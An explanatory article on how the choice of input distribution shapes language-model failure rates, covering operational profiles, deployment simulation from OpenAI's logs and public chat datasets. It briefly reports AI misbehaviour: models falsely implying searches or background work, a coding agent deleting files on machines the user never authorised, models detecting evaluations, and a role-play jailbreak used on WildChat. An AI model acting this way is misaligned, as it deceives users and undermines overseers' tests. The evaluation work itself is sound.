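# Choosing the input distribution for a language model's failure rate

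## What a failure rate measures and why the inputs must be stated

A large language model takes in text, called the prompt, and produces more text, called the response. In a chat product, the prompt is usually the whole conversation through the user's latest message. A response may fail because the model invents a court case, explains how to make a poison gas, or reports a calculation it never ran. A failure rate is the share of responses that fail, and developers consult such rates before they release a model.

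That share depends on the prompts. The same model can fail once in a hundred prompts for a tester who asks about nerve agents and once in a hundred thousand for a tester who asks about pasta. A failure rate therefore describes a model on a particular distribution of inputs, and it has no definite meaning unless that distribution is stated.

### The definition

Language models usually choose each next token (a word or a piece of a word) partly at random, so the same prompt, x, can get a good response on one try and a bad one on the next. The per-prompt failure probability, p(x), is the chance that one sampled response to x is a failure. If a tester samples 1,000 responses to one prompt and three of them fail, p(x) is somewhere near 0.003. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) call p(x) the elicitation probability in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*. They found many prompts for which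 it is small but above zero, including attempts to extract harmful instructions that the model refuses on most tries. A tester who samples one response per prompt will usually miss these failures.

Measuring a failure rate also requires a grader, a person or often a second model that labels each response as a failure or not. Graders make mistakes, and *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models* (Zhao, 2026) strictly separates a failure from the judgement about it. The distinction matters most when failures are rare. Suppose the true rate is 1 in 100,000, and the grader catches every failure but also flags 1 in 10,000 good responses by mistake. The measured rate is then about 11 in 100,000, and ten of those eleven are false alarms.

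The failure rate is the average of p(x) over the inputs:

failure rate = Σ D(x) · p(x)

Here D(x) is the probability of the input x, and the sum runs over every possible input. D is the reference distribution, the stated probability distribution over inputs and settings to which the claimed rate applies. It includes settings because the response depends on the system prompt (instructions that the provider or an application developer places before the conversation) and the decoding settings (the rules for picking each token), as well as the user's words. The formula also applies to deterministic models. Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, study models that always pick the most likely token, so every p(x) is 0 or 1 and the only randomness is in which input is drawn.

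The target deployment is the real use that the rate should describe, including its product, users, period and settings. An evaluator can state the input distribution D exactly and still have chosen one that is very different from the inputs in the target deployment.

A model's failure rate can depend heavily on D. Suppose a model fails once in a million ordinary requests and once in a hundred requests on some dangerous subject, and 0.1% of its traffic concerns that subject. Out of ten million requests, the 10,000 dangerous ones produce about 100 failures and the other 9.99 million produce about 10, for an overall rate of about 1.1 in 100,000. On a test set that contains only dangerous requests, the same model fails 1 time in 100, roughly 900 times as often, and both figures are correct. If the dangerous share of traffic doubles to 0.2%, the overall rate nearly doubles, to about 2.1 in 100,000,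 even though p(x) is the same for every x.

A failure rate measured on one input distribution can mislead when applied to another. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) averages p(x) with equal weight over 90 fixed prompts, using 9,000 responses per model, and multiplies the average by a deployment's query volume to get an expected number of incidents. The paper presents this as a first-order approximation that assumes independent queries under fixed conditions. Clustered failures don't change the expected count, so independence matters less than whether the deployment's queries have the same average p(x) as the 90 prompts. There is little reason to expect that they do, because the prompts come from a stress test. For the hypothetical model above, multiplying the failure rate on the dangerous test set by ten million requests would predict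 100,000 failures, when the true expectation is 110.

### Why open-ended text is harder than a fixed input space

Like a chat model, an image classifier that sorts photographs of skin lesions has more possible inputs than anyone could list. But the classifier's input always has the same form and its task never changes, so an evaluator can get a fair picture of its use by collecting photographs from the clinics as they arrive. A chat model takes any text, for any purpose. According to Zhao, a distribution over its uses has to cover intents, languages, levels of expertise, conversation histories, document types and any material the system has looked up, in all their combinations.

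There are too many possible inputs to list. The small models that Wu and Hilton study have a vocabulary of 48,262 tokens, which allows more than 10^93 strings of just 20 tokens. Most of those are gibberish, but even the meaningful ones are too many to list, and a prompt several paragraphs long has very likely never been sent before. An evaluator therefore cannot estimate D(x) by counting how often each x occurs, because nearly every count would be zero or one.

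Grouping prompts into tasks and counting the tasks helps, but it can hide differences between wordings of the same task. Zhao cites experiments by Sclar and colleagues in which the accuracy of one model, LLaMA-2-13B, differed by up to 76 percentage points between prompt formats with the same meaning. A tester who tries one tidy wording per task has measured p(x) at only one point for each task and may know little about the wordings that people actually type. The experiments don't show how much harm this does in practice, since that depends on which formats users send and how often.

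The way people use a model also changes over time, partly because of the model itself. Its responses become part of later prompts, so a new model that writes longer answers or asks more questions will receive different prompts from its predecessor. People also bring new tasks to a model once it can do them. Jones and colleagues note that data from a beta test can partly close the gap between test queries and deployment queries, but does not account for change over time. People can also widen the gap on purpose. Wu and Hilton describe jailbreaks, the prompts people write to get past a model's refusals, as extremely rare inputs that can become common once people look for them.

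### The operational profile

Software engineers faced a version of this problem decades ago. Cusick (2019), in *The First 50 Years of Software Reliability Engineering*, quotes a complaint from a 1968 NATO conference that a customer had to buy software "almost as an act of faith in the supplier". Musa and Ackerman (1989), in *Quantifying Software Validation*, explain that testing every input could not solve the problem, because any nontrivial program has far too many input combinations, and one that runs correctly may differ by a single bit from one that fails.

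Their way round was to treat the inputs as random draws and to specify which inputs occur and how often relative to one another. They called this specification the operational profile. The rest of the method follows from it:

- The tester defines what counts as a failure and sets a target for failure intensity, the number of failures per hour of running time.
- The tester picks test cases in proportion to the profile and records the running time between failures.
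- Testing stops when the statistics show, at a chosen level of confidence, that the software has met the target.

Musa (1993), in *Operational profiles in software-reliability engineering*, made building the profile a systematic procedure. It has up to five steps, each subdividing the result of the last: the types of customer who acquire the system, the types of user among them, the modes in which the system runs, the functions users need in each mode, and the concrete operations, each with its probability. A later version begins by identifying who or what starts an operation. For a telephone service, *How is an Operational Profile Developed?* (1999) lists subscribers, the telephone network and the system itself. The finished profile for that service, in slides by Musa (1999), lists operations with probabilities that add up to 1: 0.18 for an answered voice call with no pager, 0.17 for an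 unanswered one, 0.15 for a fax call, and so on.

Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Guo and colleagues (2025) apply the idea to language models in *A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models*. They define a model's reliability as the probability that it completes a given number of future tasks without a failure, when the tasks come from a stated operational profile. At the hypothetical rate of 1.1 in 100,000, the chance that 100,000 requests pass without a failure is about one in three. The calculation assumes independent tasks, each in a fresh session, and the researchers say this assumption does not hold for long conversations or for agents with memory and tools.

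Their evaluation also shows how the mix of inputs affects the result. Zhao, one of its co-authors, reports that GPT-4o scored 90.9% on one reading-comprehension test set and 55.2% on another. Someone whose work is 90% like the first set and 10% like the second should expect about 87% correct answers, while someone with the opposite mix should expect about 59%. The profiles in that evaluation were illustrative, not measured from actual use.

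The analogy with telephone software has limits. Engineers could list the operations of a telephone service because they had built them, but nobody designed the set of things that people ask a chat model. Musa also considered it a main advantage of the method that, if a deadline cuts testing short, the most-used operations will have had the most testing. That is sensible when failures are about equally serious, but much less attractive when the worst ones come from rare uses, because 1,000 prompts drawn in proportion to the hypothetical model's traffic would include about one on the dangerous subject.

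### The reference class problem

Philosophers of probability call the general form of this difficulty the reference class problem. For example, the chance that a particular sixty-year-old who smokes and cycles to work will live to eighty depends on which class of people we use to estimate it. Smokers, cyclists, and smokers who cycle reach eighty at different rates, and this person belongs to all three classes.

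Hájek (2007), in *The reference class problem is your problem too*, argued that the reference class problem arises in some form under rival accounts of probability as well as under the frequency account. He concluded that the basic notion is conditional probability, the probability of one thing given another. On that view, "the probability that this model fails" is incomplete until the inputs are stated, just as "the distance to Paris" is incomplete without a starting point.

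Nobody can rerun a smoking cyclist's life, but a tester can send a language model the same prompt a thousand times under the same settings and measure p(x), its failure rate on that prompt, without assigning the prompt to any class. The tester still has to decide which classes matter when choosing D, the distribution of inputs. A question about which painkillers are safe to combine is a medical question and a short question in English, and it may come from a nurse or from somebody planning an overdose. Each of these classes has its own failure rate, and sampling from the model can't show which of them should count.

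In a more hopeful recent reply, *Resolving the reference class problem at scale*, Roth and Tolbert (2025) argue that the problem is milder when making predictions about many individuals at once. They argue that purely statistical tools can efficiently reduce it at that scale, even though those tools cannot resolve it for a single individual. This probably helps a provider with millions of stored conversations more than a hospital with two hundred. Their argument concerns how to predict well for a given population, so the evaluator still has to name the population.

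### Writing down the target deployment

In practice, naming the population means writing a short specification before anyone samples anything. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, give an unusually complete one for OpenAI's chat product. These are the choices behind most of their experiments:

| Item | Choice in Williams and colleagues |
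|---|---|
| Product | ChatGPT with GPT-5-series Thinking models |
| Users | People who allow OpenAI to use their data for improving models |
| Period | Four deployments between August 2025 and March 2026 |
| Exclusions | Temporary Chats, employee traffic, ChatGPT Enterprise, API traffic, Codex traffic, conversations with file attachments |
| Weighting | Every eligible user turn has the same chance of selection |
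| Failure | A model grader's label on the final response, with a separate grader for each kind of misbehaviour |
| Unit of the rate | Failures per 100,000 turns |

The figures exclude traffic from Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, and from the API, the interface through which other companies' software calls the models. A bank that uses the same model through the API therefore cannot infer its own failure rate from these figures. Williams and colleagues say that their estimates best represent the filtered traffic. The exclusion of file attachments could matter even for ordinary ChatGPT users, since a model reading a long contract may fail in ways that a model answering a typed question does not.

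A specification can also include the decision that depends on it. Zhao's example is a customer-support system that answers billing questions. The operator accepts a given version for a given population of customers only if the one-sided 95% upper confidence bound on the rate of severe failures per billing-dispute conversation is below 2.5%. The claim holds for a stated period and lapses if the service changes beyond stated limits. The 2.5% is invented, but the form of the claim is useful because someone else could check it.

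Evaluators most easily omit the weighting. Suppose a service has 100 users. Ninety of them send 10 turns each and see a failure once in 10,000 turns. The other ten send 810 turns each and see a failure once in 1,000 turns. These ten heavy users account for 8,100 of the 9,000 total turns.

- For a random turn, the failure rate is 9.1 in 10,000.
- For a random turn of a random user, it is 1.9 in 10,000.

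The first figure is almost five times the second, even though both describe the same model, users and conversations. A third figure, the expected share of users who see at least one failure, is about 5.6% if failures are independent. Nearly all of those users are heavy users.

Which failure rate to report depends on who needs it. A provider planning how many incidents its staff must handle needs the rate per turn, because incidents come from turns. Someone who wants to know how the service treats a typical customer should give each user equal weight. A third option is to give each conversation equal weight. This produces a different result from weighting by turn whenever long conversations go wrong more or less often than short ones, because a conversation of 40 turns counts forty times as much as a single question under turn weighting but the same under conversation weighting. The evaluator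 must also decide what counts as a failed conversation. One bad turn out of forty might be enough, or the evaluator might care only whether the user's problem got solved. In Zhao's billing example, the conversation ends with an adequate answer, a hand-over to a human, the customer giving up, or a limit on its length, and the evaluator has to specify which of those endings count as failures.

### Four purposes, four distributions

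People measure failures to forecast how often they will happen, to compare models, to find unknown failures, and to test the worst cases. For some of these purposes, the target deployment's input distribution is the wrong reference, even if it is carefully specified.

When the purpose is forecasting, D should match the target deployment as closely as possible, in its proportions as well as its range of subjects. Williams and colleagues try to do this with deployment simulation, in which a new model writes the next response in conversations that users had with an earlier model.

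Comparing two models is easier in one respect: if both answer the same prompts, a gap between their failure rates is real for those prompts, wherever the prompts came from. But the gap may not hold in use. Suppose we compare the hypothetical model from before with a second model that fails on one in 1,000 dangerous requests and 20 in a million ordinary ones. On a test set of dangerous requests, the second model fails a tenth as often as the first. In traffic where 0.1% of requests are dangerous, it fails nearly twice as often, at 2.1 failures per 100,000 requests against 1.1. The second model is better again once the dangerous share passes about 0.21%. A ranking from a single test set is safe to generalise only if one model does at least as well as the other on every kind of input that matters.

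Someone looking for unknown failures has good reason to test on inputs that don't match the traffic mix. In system testing, Musa and Ackerman distinguished checking whether the software is good enough to pass on from discovering the inputs on which it breaks. For the second, they described "testing compression", which means limiting repetition so that testers don't spend time on cases unlikely to reveal anything new. Their example project had a compression factor of two, so they expected the failure intensity in operation to be half what they measured in testing. They could make that correction because they had an estimate of the factor. Someone who invents strange prompts for a chat model generally has no such estimate, and so can't convert the share of those prompts that failed into a failure rate in operation.

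The number of different faults found doesn't show how often a system fails either. Zhao cites a study by Adams of nine large IBM software products, in which about a third of the observed faults each caused a failure roughly once in 5,000 years of operation. Fixing a hundred of those faults would prevent about 0.02 failures a year, while fixing a single fault that causes a failure every five years would prevent 0.2. A long list of rare faults is still worth having if one of them could be catastrophic, but sampling inputs in proportion to traffic would be a slow way to compile it.

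Worst-case testing measures how likely a model is to fail on its worst prompts, rather than on average. Suppose one model fails on every prompt with probability 1 in 10,000, and another always fails on 1 prompt in 10,000 and never on the rest. Both have the same failure rate. If 10,000 independently drawn prompts each get one response, both also have about a 63% chance of at least one failure, which Jones and colleagues call aggregate risk. Two other measures they define do distinguish the models: worst-query risk, the highest failure probability among n sampled prompts, and behaviour frequency, the share of prompts whose failure probability exceeds some threshold. The first model's worst-query risk is 1 in 10,000 however many prompts are drawn. The second's will eventually reach 1 as more prompts are drawn, and an attacker who finds a failing prompt can use it to make the model fail every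 time.

Worst-case testing also needs a reference distribution in practice. A true maximum over all possible text would not need one, but nobody can compute it. Jones and colleagues instead forecast the maximum over n prompts drawn from a particular distribution, with the evaluation and deployment prompts both coming from it. Their forecast does not cover an attacker who draws prompts from a different distribution.

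## Sampling from a provider's own logged traffic

A provider that wants to forecast how often its next model will fail already has a large sample of relevant inputs in the stored conversations between people and its current model. Williams and colleagues tested a method at OpenAI, called deployment simulation, that uses this logged traffic directly.

### The procedure

Take the forecast for GPT-5.4, which OpenAI made from conversations with GPT-5.2. It has six steps:

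1. The researchers draw user turns at random from GPT-5.2's logs, giving every eligible turn the same chance.
2. They cut each conversation off after the chosen message. The part they keep, the prefix, may be a single question or a long exchange. GPT-5.2's reply to the chosen message goes, along with everything later.
3. GPT-5.4 writes a new reply to each prefix, in an environment that resembles the live product.
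4. An automated audit searches the new replies for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has catalogued yet.
5. The researchers add any important discoveries to their list of failures and freeze the graders, so that a later check on real traffic will use the same instructions.
6. Each grader labels the replies, and the share it flags is the forecast for that kind of failure.

The list for GPT-5.4 had 20 kinds of failure, 11 of which concerned unsafe content, such as harassment or help with violent crime. Most of the other nine were forms of deception, such as telling the user that work is going on in the background when it isn't. The graders labelled only the final reply, so a lapse by GPT-5.2 earlier in the prefix does not itself count against GPT-5.4.

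Because the draw is uniform, nobody has to guess where the new model will fail. Williams and colleagues argue that coverage then depends mostly on simulating enough turns and having an audit sensitive enough to detect the failures in them. Their example is "calculator hacking", in which GPT-5.1 used its browser tool to do arithmetic while behaving as if it had run a search. The behaviour first appeared with GPT-5.1, yet an audit of GPT-5.1's replies to older prefixes would have found it before release. It was also fairly common, so the case shows little about how well the audit would find rarer failures.

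The number of turns sampled limits how rare a failure the method can measure. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports a limit of about 1 in 200,000 messages for its experiments. At that rate, a sample of 200,000 turns would contain one failure on average, and 37% of such samples would contain none. Estimates of rates somewhat above the limit are still rough. If a grader flags ten replies out of 200,000, the measured rate is 5 in 100,000, but because of sampling error, the result is compatible with a true rate of about 2.4 to 9.2 in 100,000.

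Another advantage of real prefixes is that they don't look like tests. A model that recognises a test may behave better than it would in real use. Williams and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to sort conversations into real traffic and evaluations. It classed 5.4% of real conversations and 5.1% of simulated ones as evaluations, compared with at least 98.9% of the conversations in each group of traditional tests.

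This advantage may not last. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a simulation of coding work inside OpenAI in which the new model's reasoning showed awareness of being evaluated in 9.6% of tasks, compared with 2.8% for its predecessor on the same tasks and 0.76% in the original traffic. Several models had produced the original traffic, so part of the gap between it and the simulation may reflect differences between models. The simulation also used imitation tool responses, which could have revealed the test in a way that a plain chat would not.

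### What X → Y means

Williams and colleagues write X → Y for a simulation in which model X replies to prefixes from model Y's deployment. The arrow runs from the model that writes to the source of the prefixes, so 5.4 → 5.2 means that GPT-5.4 answers people who were talking to GPT-5.2. In terms of the failure-rate formula, the simulation estimates

rate(X → Y) = Σ D_Y(h) · p_X(h)

where h is a prefix, D_Y is the distribution of prefixes in Y's deployment, and p_X(h) is the chance that X's next reply fails. The rate that users will meet after release is

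rate(X) = Σ D_X(h) · p_X(h)

In theory, the two differ only in the distribution of prefixes, but p_X can also differ in practice because the test environment never quite matches the live one.

The notation shows what a comparison holds fixed. Comparing 5.4 → 5.2 with 5.2 → 5.2 puts both models on the same inputs in the same test environment, so a difference between them comes from the models. Comparing 5.4 → 5.2 with 5.4 → 5.4, run after release, keeps the model fixed and shows how much the older prefixes mattered.

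Each simulation stops after one reply, so Williams and colleagues call it a single-turn approximation. Suppose a user asks about a rent dispute. The old model answered at once, but the new one first asks which city the user lives in. The simulation ends with that question, and the grader finds nothing wrong. In deployment, the user names the city, and the new model may then invent a local statute. The prefix that led to this error belongs to D_X, but D_Y may contain nothing like it.

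In preliminary experiments, simulating several turns did not meaningfully improve the estimates. This is reassuring for failures that a grader can recognise in one reply, but less so for failures that build up over several turns, such as encouraging a lonely user to depend on the model. For GPT-5.4, the forecast for this category was 10.6 per 100,000 turns, and the rate after release was 32.1. Failing to simulate the build-up could explain this gap, but so could several other things.

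### What the logs leave out

OpenAI's filters remove a good deal of traffic before step 1 draws from the eligible turns. Williams and colleagues publish no ChatGPT-style failure rates for the excluded traffic, so we can only infer the direction of each bias from how people probably use each product.

| Excluded traffic | Failures it could affect most | Likely effect of the exclusion |
|---|---|---|
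| Users who refuse the use of their data | Bad answers about health, legal trouble or confidential work | Rate too low, if these users ask about such things more often |
| Temporary Chats | Sexual content, self-harm, help with crime | Rate too low |
| ChatGPT Enterprise | False claims of finished work, invented facts | Rate too low for these, too high for sexual or hateful content |
| API | Depends on the application | Either direction |
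| Codex | Deleting files, getting round access controls | Rate far too low, since ordinary chat offers few chances to do either |
| OpenAI employees | Failures that staff provoke on purpose | Removes a likely overestimate |
| File attachments | Misquoting a document, obeying instructions hidden in it | Rate too low |

ChatGPT does not keep Temporary Chats in the user's history, so people have a reason to use them for questions they don't want on record. Leaving these chats out of the sample may bias the rates of different failures differently. Including them could raise the rate for sexual content but lower the rate for emotional dependence, which probably grows in long, saved conversations.

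The API is the hardest case because each developer has different users and instructions. A company that sorts invoices may almost never see a harassing reply, while one that runs a role-play app may see many, so no single adjustment to the ChatGPT figure would work for both.

Coding agents can fail in ways that don't arise in chat. In one case from OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), a user authorised the deletion of three named virtual machines. The model could not find them, so it picked three others without asking and force-removed working files there. OpenAI studies this kind of failure in separate simulations of its own employees' coding traffic.

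If filters exclude a share s of the target deployment's traffic, and that traffic fails k times as often as the rest, the true failure rate is the measured rate multiplied by 1 + s(k − 1). With a tenth of traffic missing and failing three times as often, the true rate is 1.2 times the measured one. The missing traffic would have to fail eleven times as often to double the rate. If it never fails, the measured rate is only 11% too high, but if nearly all failures of some kind happen there, the measured rate could be too low by a factor of ten or a hundred. An evaluator can therefore probably accept these filters when measuring common failures that occur across all kinds of use, but should worry about them when measuring rare failures that people have reason to hide.

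Checking the forecast after release does not reveal this problem, because Williams and colleagues applied the same filters to the production traffic they used for the check. A forecast could match that traffic perfectly and still be wrong about Temporary Chats.

### How far back to sample

A provider must also decide which weeks of traffic to sample. A long window covers more kinds of use and is less affected by any one season or news event, but a short, recent window is closer to the traffic the new model will receive.

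Williams and colleagues chose long windows, taking GPT-5.2 conversations from 11 December 2025 to 31 January 2026 and, for the check, GPT-5.4 traffic from 12 to 26 March. The GPT-5.2 prefixes were therefore between about 40 days and three months older than the first conversations they stood in for. The earlier window also included Christmas and New Year, when people presumably ask for less help with coursework and office work than in March.

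Later analysis made the researchers doubt this choice. For each kind of failure, they compared how much the rate varied between weeks of a single deployment with how much it changed from one model to the next. The weekly variation was larger in the median category, but above the 75th percentile the change between models was larger. For a typical failure, then, choosing the wrong weeks could distort a forecast as much as ignoring the change of model. They tentatively conclude that the most recent traffic would probably have been a better choice.

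The researchers point out that OpenAI updates the system prompt and makes other adjustments while a model is live, so a jump in the failure rate from one week to the next may come from a change in the model's instructions rather than in what users ask. In that case, a forecaster who responded by choosing newer prefixes would be addressing the wrong cause.

Chance also produces weekly variation. The GPT-5.2 sample has about 200,000 conversations over seven and a half weeks, or roughly 27,000 a week. If the weekly rates come from a sample of that size, a failure that occurs 5 times in 100,000 turns would appear about 1.3 times a week on average. It could easily appear three times one week and not at all the next, even if neither the users nor the model changed. A cleaner test would run one model, under one fixed system prompt, on large samples of prefixes from each week. Any variation beyond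 chance would then have to come from the prefixes.

A service as large as ChatGPT can draw a large sample from a short window, because a single week contains far more than 200,000 turns. But a short window misses seasonal changes and unusual events. A hospital with 200 stored conversations may need to use all of them.

### Prefixes written with an older model

Every prefix longer than one message contains replies from the old model, so the new model has to continue a conversation it might never have had. If GPT-5.2 refused a request twice and the user reworded it each time, the prefix ends with a third, craftier wording. A new model that would have refused more clearly, or helped at once, might never have received that wording. The old model's mistakes can also carry over. A model that sees a promise to "keep working on this" in what appears to be its own earlier reply may be more likely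 to repeat it. The mismatch in conversations could bias the failure rate in either direction, while the repeated mistakes probably make the new model look worse. Prefixes that consist of a single user message avoid both problems.

Once GPT-5.4 had traffic of its own, Williams and colleagues measured the combined effect of the passage of time and the older model's replies. They compared GPT-5.4's replies to prefixes from GPT-5.2's traffic with its replies to prefixes from its own. If the test environment had matched the live product perfectly, the largest remaining forecast error in any category would have been about 2.5×, so neither factor made the forecasts much less accurate here. But all the models in the study belong to the GPT-5 series, and the researchers warn against treating the result as evidence about sudden changes in capability.

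New features are harder to account for, because old prefixes may never involve them. If a provider adds a connection to users' email, last month's logs contain no requests to clear out an inbox. The simulated rate of wrongly deleted messages would be zero, even if the new model often deleted the wrong ones. A larger sample would not help, because D_Y gives those requests zero probability.

The same difficulty arises when a model starts to work for much longer on each task. OpenAI paused the internal deployment of a new long-running model after a series of incidents, and concluded that a useful evaluation should match real deployment in both the length and distribution of its tasks. It then built adversarial tests from the failures it had observed. Such tests can cover the new behaviour, but they can't measure how often those failures occur in ordinary use, because they start from known failures.

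A provider can narrow the gap by letting its own staff use the new model first. For its internal coding simulations of GPT-5.5, OpenAI drew prefixes from a mixture of GPT-5.4 and pre-final GPT-5.5 traffic, according to the *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026). For GPT-5.6 Sol, it mixed traffic from GPT-5.5 and a pre-final GPT-5.6 Sol. Some of these prefixes therefore reflect how people work with a model close to the new one. This suits a forecast of internal use, but software engineers at an AI company don't represent ChatGPT's users well.

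### Removing personal details changes the prompt

OpenAI automatically removes account identifiers and identifiable information from conversations before using them. This protects users, but the new model then receives an edited prompt x′ instead of the user's original prompt x. The simulation therefore measures p(x′), which may differ from p(x).

OpenAI suspects that de-identification has already distorted one result. The simulation for GPT-5.5 suggested that the model fabricated facts more often than GPT-5.4. The grader for this category looks for replies that present something as true when the model's own reasoning indicates that it isn't. OpenAI believes that de-identification may cause false positives here and may affect the two models differently, which would make even the comparison between them unreliable. It doesn't explain how this would happen, but a model might find a blank or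 a placeholder where a name used to be, note in its reasoning that it doesn't know the name, and supply one anyway. The grader itself may also be at fault, because OpenAI later noted that it is known to have lower precision, meaning that more of the replies it flags are false alarms.

For other failures, the bias is probably in the opposite direction. If names have been removed from the prompts, a model that would reveal private details about a named person can't do so, and a model that treats people differently according to their names will look fairer than it is. An evaluator could estimate the size of the bias by running the model on edited and unedited versions of some prompts, using volunteers' conversations or invented ones where the originals are too sensitive.

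### From blog post to system card

OpenAI's use of the method has grown unevenly. Williams and two colleagues described an early version, called "production evaluations", in a December 2025 post on OpenAI's alignment blog. Williams and colleagues took most of the deception categories in their June 2026 paper from that post and refined them slightly.

OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (March 2026), a safety report published with the model, included the first forecasts of unsafe content, as a pilot. Using GPT-5.2's traffic, OpenAI estimated that 99.9534% of GPT-5.4's outputs would comply with its harassment policy, leaving about 47 violations per 100,000 outputs. OpenAI used the forecasts mainly to check for large regressions. They cover the model alone, and OpenAI expected lower violation rates in the live product because other safeguards would block some of the bad replies.

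In April, the GPT-5.5 card reported an estimate of 56 harassment violations per 100,000 turns, based on GPT-5.4's traffic. OpenAI still called the pipeline experimental and said its estimates sometimes had significant biases. The card also reported the simulation of internal coding work.

By July OpenAI considered the method more thoroughly validated because of the June paper, but it was still expanding its use, and the GPT-5.6 card gives forecasts only for Sol, the flagship of the three new models. The harassment estimate fell from 56 to 8.6 per 100,000, but OpenAI predicted that Sol would break its content rules about as often as GPT-5.5 on average. The pipeline had changed so much between the two cards that OpenAI could not fairly check its GPT-5.5 forecasts against real traffic. Rates from different cards are therefore not a time series, and it is safer to compare models within a card,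 where OpenAI runs both through the same pipeline on the same source of prefixes.

The July card also describes a different sampling method from the June paper's. Williams and colleagues sampled user turns. For GPT-5.6, OpenAI says that it sampled uniformly among conversations and regenerated the final assistant turn, yet it reports violations per 100,000 turns. Taken literally, OpenAI's method gives each conversation equal weight, regardless of its number of turns, and tests only the last turn, so the two methods can give different rates for the same model and logs. OpenAI also excluded all conversations with images or other media.

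In September the emphasis moved to coding agents. The only deployment simulation with its own section in the GPT-6 Astra card covers OpenAI employees' use of Codex, while the tests of unsafe chat replies use deliberately difficult prompts. OpenAI replayed 54,218 tasks with Astra and its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. A monitor flagged 34 of Astra's runs and 73 of GPT-5.6 Sol's for serious misbehaviour, meaning actions that a reasonable user would not expect and would strongly object to. A similar simulation for GPT-6 Sol, on 50,319 tasks, produced 42 flags, against 66 for the comparison model.

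These tasks had to include at least one tool call and a workspace that OpenAI could reconstruct, so they are a selected sample even of work within the company. Tasks that touch many outside systems are presumably harder to reconstruct, and may also offer more ways to do harm. OpenAI says the results are more useful as a signal about internal risk than as a direct measure of safety for outside customers. The results cannot be used to estimate how often Astra harasses a ChatGPT user.

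Later documents continue the pattern for chat. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), published in October for GPT-6.1 Terra, includes tests with challenging prompts, tests for users under 18 and tests of agents in its section on safe replies, but no forecast from representative traffic. OpenAI has therefore published a more suitable chat failure rate for GPT-5.6 Sol than for some newer models.

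### Who can use the logs

Only the provider can draw this sample. Outsiders can read the published rates, but they can't repeat the sampling, try a different time window or add back the excluded chats. OpenAI acknowledges that developers have better access to representative conversations than external auditors do.

Without releasing any conversation, a provider could publish how much of its traffic falls into each broad class of request and how often the model fails on each class. The traffic breakdown alone would give outsiders some information about D but none about p(x), so they would need further testing to estimate a failure rate. If the provider published only an overall failure rate, a bank or a school couldn't adjust it to its own mix of requests.

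Williams and colleagues encourage other AI laboratories to measure how well public data predict their own models' behaviour. Each laboratory would have to do this once using its private logs. Outsiders could then use the public data with some idea of the likely error.

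## Replaying public chat collections when logs are closed

A university or government safety institute cannot draw prefixes from OpenAI's logs, but it can draw them from conversations that people have agreed to publish. The rest of deployment simulation stays the same, but the prefixes come from people who had reasons to use another website instead of ChatGPT.

### Two free websites and their visitors

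For *WildChat*, Zhao, Ren and colleagues (2024) gave free access to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 to anyone who let them publish the conversation. They ran two chatbots on Hugging Face, a site where programmers share models and demos, from April 2023 to the end of April 2024. Visitors didn't need an account. The chatbots collected about a million conversations from roughly 205,000 IP addresses.

The offer probably appealed most to people who couldn't get GPT-4 elsewhere or didn't want an account attached to what they typed. *AI Fiction in the Wild* (2026) suggests that the users may have had low incomes, lived in countries that ban ChatGPT, or wanted to push the model with explicit or prohibited content. About a quarter of the IP addresses were in Russia or China, where OpenAI did not offer ChatGPT. In Zhao and colleagues' sample of 1,000 conversations, 61.9% fell under "assisting or creative writing"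 and only 6.7% were about coding, although they had expected a bias towards coding questions because of who uses Hugging Face. An evaluator therefore can't safely guess a collection's subjects from the site that hosted it.

Anonymity may have affected the content too. OpenAI's moderation tool flagged 6.05% of user turns, mostly for sexual content. A second classifier flagged 8.12%, but only 3.73% of turns were flagged by both. Some of the flagged content came from just 211 users, who sent 3,903 copies of a ready-made jailbreak that tells the model to play an unfiltered character called Narotica. A rate for sexual content measured on WildChat therefore depends partly on the habits of a few hundred people in 2023 and 2024. WildChat may also miss the jailbreaks people use now, while including old ones that newer models easily refuse.

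Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023) collected another million conversations for *LMSYS-Chat-1M* between April and August 2023, on a free website with 25 models. Visitors could talk to one model, compare two of their choice, or compare two anonymous ones. The researchers published leaderboards to keep up interest. Most users were hobbyists and researchers trying out models. *How User-AI Mistreatment Occurs and Matters in Conversational Systems?* (2026) describes the conversations as evaluation sessions, with adversarial and explicit prompts concentrated near the start.

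One of the main attractions of real prefixes is that they don't look like tests. But when GPT-5.2 mistook real ChatGPT conversations for evaluations, Williams and colleagues found that the users were often testing the model informally or asking for help with school assignments. A model would probably make this mistake more often with a collection full of people testing models.

In the LMSYS data, prompts can also vary greatly between models on a single website. Two open models, Vicuna-33B and Llama-2-13B-chat, each had about 30,000 conversations. The moderation tool flagged something the user wrote in 23% of the Vicuna-33B conversations and 2.8% of the Llama ones. Perhaps people who wanted explicit stories went to the model that would write them, or perhaps a few scripts account for the difference. Zheng and colleagues found clusters of near-identical prompts, probably submitted by scripts,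 and deliberately kept such data to reflect the actual traffic. Either way, pooling the 25 models means averaging over different audiences. Nearly half the conversations were with Vicuna-13B, so many of the longer prefixes contain replies from a weak 2023 model.

### How WildChat differs from ordinary use

Hicke and Tomlinson (2026), in *Adopt ≠ Adapt*, compared WildChat with 2024 conversations from Bing Copilot, Microsoft's consumer chat assistant. A model labelled the subject of each conversation. These are some of the shares among light users, meaning people active on ten days or fewer:

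| Subject | Bing Copilot | WildChat |
|---|---|---|
| Creative writing and editing | 3.5% | 21.6% |
| Programming and scripting | 5.1% | 14.5% |
| Entertainment | 4.8% | 2.8% |
| Travel and tourism | 3.2% | 0.6% |
| Shopping | 1.7% | 0.6% |
| Small talk | 2.4% | 2.4% |

Suppose a model invents museum opening hours, but only when people are planning trips. Travel's share of conversations in WildChat is about a fifth of its share in Copilot, so replaying WildChat would underestimate the failure rate for Copilot's light users by a factor of about five. Weighting conversations by subject can correct a known difference in subject mix if the collection has enough conversations on each subject.

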